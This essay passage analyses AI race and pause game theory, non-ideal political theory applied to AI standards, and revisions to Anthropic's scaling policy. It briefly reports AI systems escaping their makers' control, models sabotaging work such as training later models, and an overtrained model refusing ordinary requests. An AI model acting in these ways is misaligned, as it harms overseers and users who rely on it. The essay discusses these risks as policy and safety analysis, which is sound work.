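1. If a state races and wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. If it pauses and wins, there is none.
2. Racing raises a state's chance of winning against a rival that pauses.
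3. A safe win is worth 1. A safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage, so losing is worth nothing if the winner takes all.
4. A catastrophe costs both states *C*, which can be greater than 1.

The model also contains a measure of technological uncertainty. When this is low, small differences in capability or speed usually decide the race. At the low value that Roussel and colleagues use in their main case, a state that races against an equal rival that pauses wins 82% of the time. With a winner-takes-all prize, their formulas give these average payoffs for each of two equal states:

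| Cost of catastrophe, *C* | Both pause | Both race | Racing against a pauser | Pausing against a racer | Stable outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.57 | 0.06 | Both race |
| 5 | 0.50 | −0.33 | 0.08 | −0.43 | Both pause, or both race |
| 10 | 0.50 | −1.08 | −0.53 | −1.04 | Both pause |

The game is a prisoner's dilemma when *C* is 1 and an assurance game when *C* is 5. Pausing is the better reply to a rival that pauses once *C* exceeds about 1.6, and to a rival that races once *C* exceeds about 8.9. When *C* is 5, a state should pause if it sees more than about a 20% chance that its rival will, which is far less assurance than Hobbes seems to have wanted.

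Unequal states behave differently. If the leader would win 88% of the time when both states make the same choice, it does best to pause once *C* exceeds about 1.4, whatever the laggard does. The laggard keeps racing until *C* reaches about 3.6. Between these values, the leader pauses alone out of self-interest and the laggard tries to overtake it. Roussel and colleagues call this case "Subversion", and it is close to what American critics of a pause fear.

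The model's weakest assumption is about what a pause means. When both states pause, one still wins, safely, and each gets 0.5 on average because each has an even chance of winning. That describes careful development more than a prohibition, under which nobody would win. If a state valued a world without superintelligence no more than defeat, it would gain by racing alone until *C* reached about 5.7, instead of 1.6. A state that likes the world as it is would be easier to persuade to pause.

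The results also depend on governments accepting the 15% risk estimate, which Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of experts. If a government thought racing carried a 2% risk for the same gain in speed, it would pause alongside a pausing rival only if *C* exceeded about 18.

Roussel and colleagues argue that concern is rising, and cite open letters, opinion polls, the Bletchley summit and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. This evidence is mixed. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and a government can set up an institute to test models without rating a catastrophe as many times worse than defeat. Two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 letter and the Statement. This is a reason to check how they chose their evidence of public and official concern, though it does not affect the algebra.

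### When racing defeats its own purpose

Katzke and Futerman use Aschenbrenner's own premises to argue against him. They grant that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. They argue that, on these assumptions, a racing state faces three dangers, one after another.

A racing state's rivals may attack before it finishes, and Patell and Guest hope to reduce this danger through reassurance. A nuclear-armed rival would have a strong reason to attack if superintelligence could disable its deterrent. Rivals might hold off if they didn't understand what was at stake, but the case for racing assumes that states are well informed. They might also hold off if they didn't know about the project, but a project of this size would be hard to hide. And if they held off because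 they thought they could win themselves, the racing state's own victory would be uncertain.

A state that overtakes its rivals may lose control of the AI it builds. A system that could overpower a superpower's military would also threaten its makers, and racing leaves them less time to learn to control it. If the state keeps control, whoever directs the system gains enormous power at home, which could end the American democracy that the race was meant to protect.

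Katzke and Futerman conclude that the states are in a trust dilemma, also called an assurance game. The remedy is a way to verify that nobody is building superintelligence.

Their case for verification assumes that such a project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI and would have little connection to the rest of the economy. This premise is weak because frontier developers sell general-purpose models to the public and train stronger ones on the same kind of chips. Scher and colleagues find no clear line even between AI chips and other advanced chips, so their treaty requires monitoring and on-site inspections of all large clusters. The assumption that governments are well informed is also doubtful, since they may disagree about the risk as much as developers do.

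Roussel and colleagues cite *Against racing to AGI* (2025), in which Leonard Dung (also one of Roussel's co-authors) and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum question Aschenbrenner's first premise, that the winner would gain a decisive advantage. If the winner's advantage in the moratorium game falls from 1 to 0.7, equal states have reason to pause together once *C* exceeds 0.8, half the earlier threshold.

Together, the two arguments challenge the case for racing. If the prize is total dominance, rivals have reason to go to war over it, and if the prize is smaller, it justifies less risk. But a lead, perhaps in cyberattacks or economic growth, could be large enough to be worth having and still too small to provoke a war. The argument against a decisive advantage also depends on what governments believe, because a state that wrongly expects total dominance has the same motive to race as one that is right.

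### The cost of waiting

All of these arguments assume that a joint halt would be good if the two governments could arrange it. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who helped draw attention to the dangers of superintelligence, now questions whether a long halt would be good. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that worked as intended might cure most of the diseases that kill them, including ageing.

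In Bostrom's simplest model, people live an average of 40 more years without superintelligence and 1,400 more years with it, if it does not kill everyone at once. The 1,400 years is the life expectancy of someone whose death rate stayed at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If the risk that superintelligence kills everyone is *x*, building it lengthens the average life when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which holds for any risk below 97%. This result depends heavily on how well superintelligence counters ageing. If it added only 20 years, the acceptable risk would fall to 33%.

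Another option is to wait for better safety methods. With a life expectancy of 40 years, about 2.5% of people die each year. If the risk of disaster is 10%, an extra year's delay lengthens lives only if it cuts that risk by at least about 2.2 percentage points. Even a halt that removed the whole risk would lengthen lives only if it lasted no more than about four years. Scher and colleagues, who use 10% as an example of an unacceptable risk, want to be ready to wait for decades.

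In Bostrom's more detailed models, a delay is often best, but usually a short one. In many, it is best to develop the technology quickly, then pause for months or a few years before deploying it, because researchers would learn most from studying the actual system. In others, the initial risk is so high and safety research so slow that it is best to wait much longer or never launch. Bostrom also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

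These calculations count only people alive now. Bostrom leaves the interests of future generations for later work, and notes his earlier finding that very long delays can be worthwhile if they reduce the risk of extinction. Among people alive now, the old and the sick have more to gain from faster development than the young and healthy. Bostrom also admits that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once.

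A longer average life also does not settle who may take the gamble. A patient can consent to surgery, but nobody has asked the public whether it accepts a 10% risk of death in return for a chance at 1,400 years of life. The Statement's demand for public buy-in addresses that problem, unlike Bostrom's 97% threshold. His argument is much stronger against a halt of decades than against the six-month pause requested in the 2023 letter or a pause that ends when safety research stops making useful progress.

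## How non-ideal theory has been applied to AI standards

A developer that cannot bring about a joint pause can still take smaller steps, such as delaying one model by three months, sharing a safety test with its rivals, or training a model and holding back its release. Philosophers disagree about whether choosing well among such steps requires a picture of the ideal, in which every developer waits until safeguards are adequate. Writers on AI have had much the same argument, first about fair decisions by algorithms and later about how to train language models.

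### Comparing steps with and without an ideal

Amartya Sen thinks people can judge which of two arrangements is more just without knowing what perfect justice is, just as they can judge which of two mountains is taller without knowing which is the tallest in the world. As Kamm explains in *Sen on Justice and Rights*, he doesn't think people need a complete ranking either. They can know that one arrangement is less just than another while remaining unsure about a third, and Sen would have them remove the injustices they recognize instead of pursuing perfect justice. On this view, a developer doesn't need a theory of perfect AI governance to see that testing whether a model can help someone make biological weapons is better than releasing it untested.

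Safety comparisons don't seem to depend on an ideal. If one model has a 1% chance of causing a disaster and another has a 3% chance, the first is safer, and nobody has to imagine a model with no risk to know that. Some other comparisons do depend on an ideal. For example, a judge can't tell which of two copies of a painting is more faithful without knowing the original.

*Amartya Sen's Redundancy and Priority Claims in The Idea of Justice* (2010) rejects Sen's claim that ideal theory is redundant but accepts his claim that theorists should give priority to practical improvements. An AI developer could likewise put near-term steps first without deciding that ideals are useless.

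A. John Simmons's *Ideal and Nonideal Theory* (2010) defends a larger role for the ideal. He worries that a local improvement can prevent a society from reaching a better state. Hendrix (2010) explains in *Where Should We Expect Social Change in Non-Ideal Theory?* that Simmons wants each policy to be part of a strategy for ending all of a society's injustices. It can therefore be right to choose a policy that is worse for now if the better one would make justice permanently unreachable.

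Suppose the leading American developers could agree on strict safety tests, but only by excluding Chinese companies. The agreement would cut the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 8%, but the Chinese companies would then refuse any wider agreement. Looser tests open to everyone would cut the risk only to 9%, but with probability *p* they would lead to a wider agreement that cut it to 2%. The average risk under the looser tests is 9 − 7*p* percent, so they are the better choice if *p* is above about 14%.

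This example supports Simmons's point about routes, because comparing only the immediate risks would favour the strict tests. But the calculation uses a state that is merely better, with a 2% risk, and would give the same result if nobody could describe a perfect one. Sen could accept the calculation by counting later chances among the consequences of each step. Estimating *p* is much harder. Even the best forecasters do little better than chance on social and political questions much more than five to ten years ahead. The philosopher Karl Popper also warned that people who pursue a distant goal may change it along the way, and then find that their first steps led away from the new one.

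### Three tests for a transitional policy

Simmons takes from Rawls three tests for a policy meant to move a society from injustice towards justice:

1. The policy must be morally permissible, which rules out serious harm to anyone's legitimate interests along the way.
2. It must be politically possible, so that there is some hope of putting it into practice as things stand.
3. It must be likely to be effective in moving the society in the right direction.

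Hendrix lists a fourth standard from the same discussion, which is to reduce the worst injustices first.

Sabotaging a careless rival's data centre might be possible and effective, but it would hardly be permissible. A worldwide halt starting next month might be permissible and effective, but it isn't politically possible. A developer's own three-month delay is possible if its directors agree and it has enough cash to get through the delay. Whether the delay would be effective depends on how the developer uses the time and how its rivals react.

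Simmons leaves the first test to moral philosophers and thinks the other two require social science and detailed knowledge of the society in question. In an AI race, that means knowing how quickly rivals are moving and what would make them slow down. A developer can therefore use the tests to identify what it needs to find out, but its rivals may be keeping that information secret.

### When half a reform is worse than none

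In 1956 the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published a theorem that makes effectiveness harder to judge. They showed that if one condition for the best outcome can't be met, meeting all the others is in general no longer best, and meeting more of the conditions is not always better than meeting fewer.

Suppose a product costs £2 a unit to make, and each unit causes £6 of pollution damage that makers and buyers ignore. At a price of £*P*, buyers take 12 − *P* units. The best outcome requires competition among makers and a tax of £6 a unit to cover the damage. This table gives the total benefit to society in pounds, after subtracting the damage and counting the tax revenue as a benefit:

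| | No pollution tax | Pollution tax |
|---|---|---|
| **One monopolist** | 7.5 | 6 |
| **Competing makers** | −10 | 8 |

An untaxed monopolist sells 5 units at £7 each. Competition without the tax brings the price down to £2, so buyers take 10 units and the pollution outweighs all the gains. The tax without competition makes the monopolist cut its sales to 2 units, when the best number is 4. Either reform alone makes things worse, but the two together produce the best outcome.

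Safety standards can interact in the same way. In an ideal world, every developer would wait for adequate safeguards and publish all its research so that others could check it. If some developers don't wait, publishing everything may help them build dangerous models sooner. A conscientious developer might then do better to publish only its safety methods, even though this is further from the ideal of openness.

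The theorem shows only that a partial reform can do harm, so it does not justify dropping a standard whenever rivals ignore it. In the pollution example, the harm can be traced to a particular cause, such as a tax that reduces sales that are already too low. A developer that reasons this way, as Anthropic does in its safety policy, has to identify the corresponding cause in its own case.

### Fairness measures and a decision on admissions

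In much of the work on fair algorithms, researchers imagine a fair world, choose a measure of how far a system's decisions depart from it, and adjust the algorithm to reduce the departure. Fazelpour and Lipton (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, call this method ideal theory on a small scale. One common measure of the departure is demographic parity, which requires a system to accept the same share of applicants from each group.

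Fazelpour and Lipton use admissions to a graduate programme in computer science to illustrate the problem. Lipton and other colleagues had earlier studied algorithms that must meet two conditions suggested by a fair world. The algorithms can't use an applicant's sex, and they must accept men and women at the same rate. In the admissions example, the algorithm met both conditions by favouring applicants whose other details, such as their subfield, suggested that they were women.

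To see who can lose from this, suppose 100 men and 50 women apply for 45 places, and the men and women in each subfield are equally qualified.

| | Women, machine learning (20 apply) | Women, human-computer interaction (30 apply) | Men, machine learning (80 apply) | Men, human-computer interaction (20 apply) | Women admitted | Men admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 8 | 3 | 32 | 2 | 22% | 34% |
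| Parity without considering sex | 6 | 9 | 24 | 6 | 30% | 30% |
| Parity by considering sex | 12 | 3 | 28 | 2 | 30% | 30% |

The algorithm that ignores sex reaches parity by moving places from machine learning to human-computer interaction. Women in machine learning, where they are scarcest, lose two of their eight places, and men in human-computer interaction gain four. An algorithm that considered sex could reach parity by admitting more women in machine learning. Both algorithms satisfy demographic parity perfectly, so the university can't use that measure to choose between them. Fazelpour and Lipton add that algorithms that ignore sex could encourage women to apply only in fields where they are already well represented.

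They recommend starting from the complaint instead of the ideal, a method they take from the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson. The university would ask why women are scarce in machine learning, who is responsible, and what its intervention would change. If its own staff drive women away, it has to change their conduct. If the cause is in schools, the university might do more good by recruiting and teaching than by adjusting the algorithm. This approach still uses ideals as hypotheses about what would solve the problem, and people should revise them if the solutions fail.

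Fazelpour and Lipton criticize ideal theory for assuming that almost everyone complies, which leaves open what to expect of a decision-maker when others neglect their duties. A university controls only its own decisions and can't undo every earlier injustice by changing them. A developer likewise controls only its own models. Under Fazelpour and Lipton's method, a developer would ask why its rivals are racing. If the rivals wrongly believe that the developer is close to a breakthrough, it could let inspectors show them otherwise. If investors are pressuring all of them, it could support a law that binds the whole industry.

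But inspections and laws take time, and the method offers the developer little guidance on what to do in the meantime. Fazelpour and Lipton acknowledge a related gap. They call for a framework to determine when a particular decision-maker should or may intervene, but they do not supply one.

### Ideals that suit their authors

A measure of fairness can also protect the company that uses it. Fazelpour and Lipton cite Pymetrics, a hiring platform that used demographic parity alone to claim its system was "proven to be free of gender and ethnic bias". This is a commercial example of the realist's charge that a standard can disguise someone's interest.

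In 2005, the philosopher Charles Mills argued that ideal theory in political philosophy works as ideology, because it relies on "idealization to the exclusion, or at least marginalization, of the actual". In his view, it leaves out domination and exploitation, and it appeals most to privileged people, whose lives come closest to the ideal. *Ideal theory in AI ethics* (Estrada, 2020) applies this criticism to AI ethics researchers.

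Estrada does not accuse these researchers of bad faith. The field brings together engineers, philosophers and others who can easily agree that fairness is a virtue but would struggle to agree on what it requires in a particular case. Keeping the discussion abstract lets them work together. Technology companies also help fund the field, and its members seldom argue for banning a technology or question the working conditions behind the industry's profits. Estrada wants them to start with the people a technology harms.

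This explanation is plausible, but Estrada doesn't test it, for instance by comparing researchers who take industry money with those who don't. An ideal can be correct even if it suits powerful people. Mills's charge is more useful as a reason to check who would pay for a standard. If a rule required $50 million of safety tests for every new model, the leading developers could easily afford them, but a smaller rival might have to close. The drafters would then need to show that cheaper tests would not be enough.

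That check is more useful to people who write standards for a whole industry than to a developer that has to decide whether to wait while others train. Estrada also welcomed the field's move away from scenarios about superintelligence, which describe some of the dangers the training standard is supposed to prevent.

Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026), in *Between Niti and Nyaya*, offer a more precise way to look behind a rule. They borrow two terms from Sen: *niti* for the rules and bodies that a government sets up, and *nyaya* for what people actually get from them. They ask four questions about any rule on AI:

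- Who is affected?
- What harm does someone track?
- Where can a person complain?
- Who has the authority to correct the harm?

Researchers studied 49 documents from 19 American states and interviewed nine members of North Carolina's AI Leadership Council. North Carolina tells its agencies to notify people who may be affected by AI, but the same document says it creates no enforceable right. The state can therefore see what its systems are doing before the people affected can challenge them.

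Gaikwad and colleagues wrote about government agencies, but frontier developers can raise the same problem. A developer may publish detailed reports on its models' dangers while giving no outsider the power to stop a release. Answering the last two questions would make its promise harder to abandon under competitive pressure. But the answers would not bind its rivals, and they would show only that a remedy exists. Gaikwad and colleagues look for complaint procedures because the results of new policies aren't yet visible, but an office that accepts complaints may never correct anything.

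### Training a model without an ideal

A developer can change its own model without its rivals' help, which makes the training of language models an easier subject for non-ideal theory. Pattison (2025), in *The Non-Ideal Turn in AI Alignment*, argues that developers already do this training without first working out an ideal of justice. The main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which works as follows:

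1. The model writes two answers to the same request.
2. A person, or sometimes another AI system, chooses the better or less harmful answer.
3. The developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict these choices.
4. The developer uses the reward model's scores to train the first model to give better answers.

Nobody has to describe a perfect answer at any stage. Developers also hire people to provoke harmful answers, and they fix failures as they find them. Even the written principles that Anthropic used in its early "constitutional" training do not amount to a theory of justice. Its researchers said they selected the initial 16 "in an ad hoc manner". Pattison compares the work to climbing out of a pit, which people can leave by many routes, rather than looking for the highest mountain.

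Pattison's conclusion depends partly on a broad definition of non-ideal theory, which includes any attempt to act justly that deals with present conditions without first specifying perfect justice. Most engineering would fit this definition. Developers have reduced some harms from language models without an ideal, but this doesn't show that comparisons alone would solve harder problems.

One of Pattison's own examples gives Simmons some support. If a developer trains a model too long on avoiding harm, the model stops answering requests, because refusing is almost always the harmless choice. Each comparison may favour a slightly more cautious answer, but together they produce a useless model. The developer can recognise this as a failure only because it also wants the model to be helpful. It has to look beyond the next comparison to notice the problem, though it doesn't need a picture of the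 perfect model.

Pattison allows that ideals may become more useful as AI systems take on larger tasks. A system that advises on policies for future generations may need some account of a good long-term outcome. A system meant to improve people's lives, and not merely avoid harming them, needs a standard for what counts as an improvement. Shared principles might also help a model handle conflicts between cultures or between individual freedom and collective welfare.

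Fixing failures as they appear also assumes that developers will survive their mistakes. That assumption is reasonable when a model gives offensive answers, but dangerous when a model could help someone start a pandemic, because the first failure could be catastrophic.

Competition makes the method even less useful, because a developer can improve its own model without making a rival's any safer. But Pattison's pit suggests where rivals might begin to agree. Companies with different ideas of a good future could all accept a rule that no model should help anyone make a biological weapon. Each would still need assurance that the others were following it.

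### Directions of change

In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2020), Nick Bostrom, Allan Dafoe and Carrick Flynn look for advice that people with different ideals could share. They call their method a vector field approach. A vector field attaches an arrow to every point in a space. Here each point is an existing view about policy, and its arrow shows how that view should change given the special circumstances that superintelligence would create. For example, two people who disagree about how much a government should spend to prevent accidents may still agree that it should spend more if an accident could kill everyone.

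Their list of desiderata, or desirable features of policy, falls under four headings:

- **Efficiency:** gain the benefits of the technology, put more effort into safety, avoid disastrous failures of coordination and reduce turbulence.
- **Allocation:** give everyone a share of the benefits, satisfy a wide range of values and keep some continuity with existing claims.
- **Population:** prevent the mistreatment of digital minds and prepare for rapid growth in their numbers.
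- **Process:** make decisions with more technical understanding and wisdom, act quickly when necessary and adapt as circumstances change.

These directions can guide a developer that has no settled view of the future. Companies that spend 5% and 30% of their budgets on safety can both conclude that they should spend more as their models become more powerful. But the list doesn't specify how to weigh its items against each other. For example, a three-month delay may make a model safer but postpone its benefits, and safety and benefits are both on the list.

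Lipsey and Lancaster's theorem creates a further difficulty, since a change that would be good if every developer made it can do harm if only one does. Avoiding a race is desirable for the group, but it doesn't follow that a single developer would help prevent one by slowing down. It might merely lose its influence over the others.

### The case for describing a destination

In a 2018 research agenda, Dafoe also identified a field called AI ideal governance, which studies the institutions and norms that should eventually govern AI. A researcher in this field might ask what a company truly committed to safety would write into its constitution, and then how today's companies could adopt it.

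Critics say such visions are dangerous because utopian plans have often left little room for people who want to live differently, and because a sufficiently attractive future can seem to justify present suffering. Defenders reply that an ideal can include freedom to choose among ways of life, and that people can treat it as provisional. The reply is fair, but it brings back Popper's problem, since the more readily people expect to revise the ideal, the less they should sacrifice now to reach it.

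Critics also argue that a distant ideal discourages people by showing how far they are from it, and that warnings of extinction motivate them better. Defenders answer that hope motivates some people more than fear does. They concede that an ideal may put people off if it seems too strange. This could be hard to avoid, since a world with advanced AI may be as unfamiliar to people today as a modern democracy would have been to a medieval courtier.

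Defenders have a better answer to critics' further doubt that ideals help anyone act, because different ideals can call for different policies today. If people want AI to take over only the dull parts of their jobs, developers should build systems that work alongside them, whereas if people want AI to do all the work, governments should consider a universal basic income. An ideal can also help a developer avoid steps that would be hard to undo. For example, a developer that thinks a public body should eventually oversee powerful models should avoid contracts that would prevent it from handing over its safety records.

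This modestly supports using ideals as one source of plans among several. It doesn't show that a developer must work out the ideal first. A description of good institutions also doesn't specify how a developer should behave before its rivals have joined them. A plan that sets out what each party should do at each stage could fill some of that gap.

### A developer whose rivals are already training

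Suppose a developer is three months away from adequate safeguards, and its rivals have begun training comparable models without waiting. It can train and release its own model now, wait for three months, or train now under tight security and hold back the release until the safeguards are ready. Under the training standard, it has to wait. These made-up estimates give the risk of catastrophe in percentage points, treating small risks as if they simply added up:

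| | Risk from its own model | Risk from rivals' models | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train and release now | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Wait three months | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| Train now, release later | 2 | 6 | 8 |

Training now and releasing later gives the lowest total, because on these estimates the rivals take more risks when the developer falls behind. If waiting raised the rivals' risk by less than one point, instead of two, waiting would be best. Sen's method is enough for this comparison, and no ideal would improve the estimates. A developer using Fazelpour and Lipton's method would also ask why the rivals would take more risks if it waited, and whether it could prevent that. Simmons would also ask whether training now would make a later agreement harder to reach.

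If the estimates are right, the developer can lower the total risk only by raising the risk its own model poses to the public from 1 point to 2. Bernard Williams thought that people have a special responsibility for what they do themselves. The public has also not agreed to the trade. The first of Simmons's tests, moral permissibility, applies here. Hendrix notes that neither Simmons nor Rawls defined that test very precisely, so the developer still has to decide how much risk it may impose on other people on the grounds that its rivals are imposing more.

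## Company safety policies that depend on what rivals do

Anthropic has had to decide publicly how much risk a developer may impose on others because its rivals impose more. In September 2023 it promised not to train or release models capable of causing a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) repeated the promise. This was a unilateral commitment, meant to hold whatever rivals did. In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew it and made new promises, some of which are contingent commitments, whose content depends on what rivals do.

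### The promise of 2023

The original policy consisted of if-then rules about Anthropic's own models. For example, if a model became able to help people make biological weapons, Anthropic had to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. If its models improved faster than its safeguards, it had to pause. Anthropic called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level (ASL), and described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined.

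From October 2024, a footnote to this promise allowed Anthropic to consider weaker safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous capability without adequate ones. If it weakened them, Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI and press the American government to regulate.

When Anthropic (2026) announced the 2026 rewrite, it said it had hoped the policy would force its own staff to treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model, and that other companies would copy the rules. It had also hoped that each time a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would help persuade governments and rivals to act, so that a company would have support by the time it could no longer manage the safeguards alone.

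The first two hopes largely came true. Anthropic built better classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests and answers) to meet ASL-3, and it activated the full set of safeguards in May 2025 at what it called reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of the original announcement. So for more than two years, a developer in a competitive market followed a version of the training standard. This is evidence against the claim that developers cannot comply, although the policy had not yet required Anthropic to stop while others continued.

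The hope of persuading others mostly failed, partly because nobody could tell exactly when a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low. Passing did not show that the risk was high either, and laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available before they ended. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It published the rewritten policy two weeks later.

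### Could one company's pause make the world less safe?

Anthropic based the change on a collective action problem, where each party's sensible choice leads to a result they would all rather avoid. It argued in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) that the public cares about the total risk from all developers. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for. The argument is the pessimistic form of the realist objection and resembles Lipsey and Lancaster's theorem on the second best.

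In a hypothetical example, three developers, A, B and C, each plan to train four powerful models next year. Each of A's models has a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe, each of B's 1% and each of C's 2%. Adding these small risks gives a total chance of roughly 14%. If A pauses, its customers and investors may move to B and C, which would then each train the same number of extra models.

| | A's models | B's models | C's models | Total risk |
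|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody pauses | 4 | 4 | 4 | 14 |
| A pauses, rivals add none | 0 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| A pauses, rivals add two | 0 | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| A pauses, rivals add four | 0 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| A pauses, rivals add four, and C adopts B's safeguards | 0 | 6 | 6 | 12 |

A's pause removes 2 points, and each extra model adds 1.5 on average. The pause therefore raises the total only if B and C replace more than a third of the models that A gives up. How many they can replace depends partly on their access to chips. If chips are scarce and A keeps its own, B and C may be able to train only a few extra models. If A rents its chips from a cloud company that can rent them to C instead, B and C may replace nearly all of A's models.

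Losing A's safety research could also raise the total risk. If B and C rely on that research, and their models become more than a sixth riskier without it, the pause does harm even if they train no extra models. But a company that stops training larger models can still do safety research on the ones it has.

The argument also requires A to be more careful than the companies that would replace it. If A's models actually carried a 1.5% risk each, full replacement would leave the total unchanged. B can make the same argument even though it is less careful than A, because if B pauses and A and C each replace half of its models, the total rises from 14 points to 15. Only C, the most careless, would lower the total if it paused alone and the other two replaced its models. A and B could each honestly decline to pause, although the risk would fall to zero if all three paused.

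Anthropic gave no estimate of how much of its work rivals would take over, or of how much riskier their models would be.

### Company plans and recommendations for everyone

Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks every frontier developer should do. The table in the current text, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), has four rows, which come to roughly this:

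| What AI systems can do | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve its ASL-3 safeguards | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Extend those safeguards to more uses and advise governments on detection | Make the same argument for well-resourced attackers |
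| Sabotage important work, such as the training of later models | Publish the systems' capabilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the overall risk | Make a strong argument that the systems won't carry out such sabotage |
| Automate or greatly speed up research, starting with AI research | Pursue ambitious security projects, log and analyse all critical development work, and test its models' alignment | Secure models against the strongest states and the company's own insiders, and show that the models lack dangerous goals |

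Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendations for known weapons and for sabotage, but does not guarantee it. The table's two columns differ most in the last row, where Anthropic says it "cannot unilaterally make guarantees". It has therefore withdrawn its promise mainly for the models that would matter most in a race.

When Anthropic announced the rewrite, it also claimed that safeguards at this level might be impossible for one company. Its example was the top security level defined by RAND, an American research organization, which RAND describes as "currently not possible". But Anthropic recommends only the level below that for the industry. The example therefore doesn't show that the recommended safeguards are impossible, and they may only be expensive.

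Anthropic has replaced the old limit with a Frontier Safety Roadmap of nonbinding goals and a Risk Report published every three to six months. To justify continuing mainly because rivals impose the risk anyway, it must compare its models and safeguards with theirs, explain the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company, must then approve the report, which normally needs approval only from the chief executive and one other officer. Anthropic has also promised to admit when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, however careless its rivals are.

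### The three clauses of Appendix A

An appendix lists what Anthropic promises to do in three situations. A "highly capable" model is one that crosses the threshold for automating AI research.

| Clause | Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|---|
| Lead | Anthropic has, or will very soon have, a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as needed until it can, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
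| Matching | Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make this argument | Match or exceed those competitors' overall safety, and delay as needed until it does |
| Upgrade | Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could introduce at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

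Under the lead clause, a leader has to use its lead to work on safety, as the leader does in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. If Anthropic is six months ahead and needs three months to complete its safeguards, it has to wait until they are complete. If it needs nine months, the promise may lapse when rivals catch up after six, and Anthropic may then continue with its safeguards unfinished.

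None of the clauses requires a delay in the case realists worry about most. Suppose two competitors are close behind Anthropic, one careful and one careless. The lead clause does not apply, because Anthropic is not far enough ahead. The matching clause does not apply either, because it requires evidence that every close competitor is careful. A secretive competitor would have the same effect, since Anthropic would lack evidence that it is careful.

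Anthropic can still pause in such a case, and it made this explicit in version 3.1, in April 2026. Later that year, Amodei (2026) announced a voluntary training delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. But rivals cannot count on Anthropic to pause, because it is not required to.

### Redefining the threshold

Later versions kept the three clauses but changed other parts of the policy. Version 3.2 gave the trust power to demand an external review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 redefined the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons to cover models that can replace the few specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need. Version 3.4, from July 2026, requires Anthropic to say so if it removes material from a public report. It also requires that at least 200 employees see the full report, instead of all staff with ordinary clearance. In early December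 2026, Anthropic still listed 3.4 as the latest version.

The most important changes concern the threshold for automated research, because the lead and matching clauses depend on it. In version 3.0, a model crossed the threshold if it could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. Version 3.1 clarified that this meant progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. Under version 3.4, Anthropic can also declare the threshold met without naming a model if it observes or expects progress at twice the normal rate and automation is plausibly a large part of the cause. For example, if normal progress multiplied a model's effective computing power by 9 in a year, twice that rate would multiply it by 81.

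Under version 3.4, the threshold is also not met if AI tools make progress much faster than it would be without them, but the overall pace is constant or slowing because other sources of progress are running out. Anthropic explained that it wants to detect the start of runaway acceleration. This is a reasonable aim, but a company could then rely heavily on AI to do its research without triggering its own promises.

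On 10 November 2026, in a filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic based this decision on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had said its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was not certain of this. Both statements can be true, because the threshold can concern the pace of progress across models. But the lead clause also requires a highly capable model that exists or will exist very soon, and clear evidence about competitors. The filing does not settle whether any promise to delay now applies, and Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications".

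### Objections to the change

Critics can say that Anthropic broke its promise. Competition was easy to foresee in 2023, so Hobbes would not have accepted it as an excuse. Employees who joined Anthropic because of the pause rule, and companies that copied the rule, may have reason to feel misled.

Anthropic replies that it always intended the policy to change as it learned more, and that it had warned that later safeguards might need help from governments. It could have kept the old form by defining ASL-4 so that compliance was easy, but it thought this would defeat the purpose. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, takes a similar view in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It prefers honesty about constraints to commitments that a company won't follow, but worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

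The reply is strong against the charge of deceit, since Anthropic announced the change before it had to choose between pausing and breaking the rule. It is weaker against the charge of unreliability, because rivals have little reason to rely on a promise that a company may rewrite when it becomes hard to keep, even if the company explains each revision honestly.

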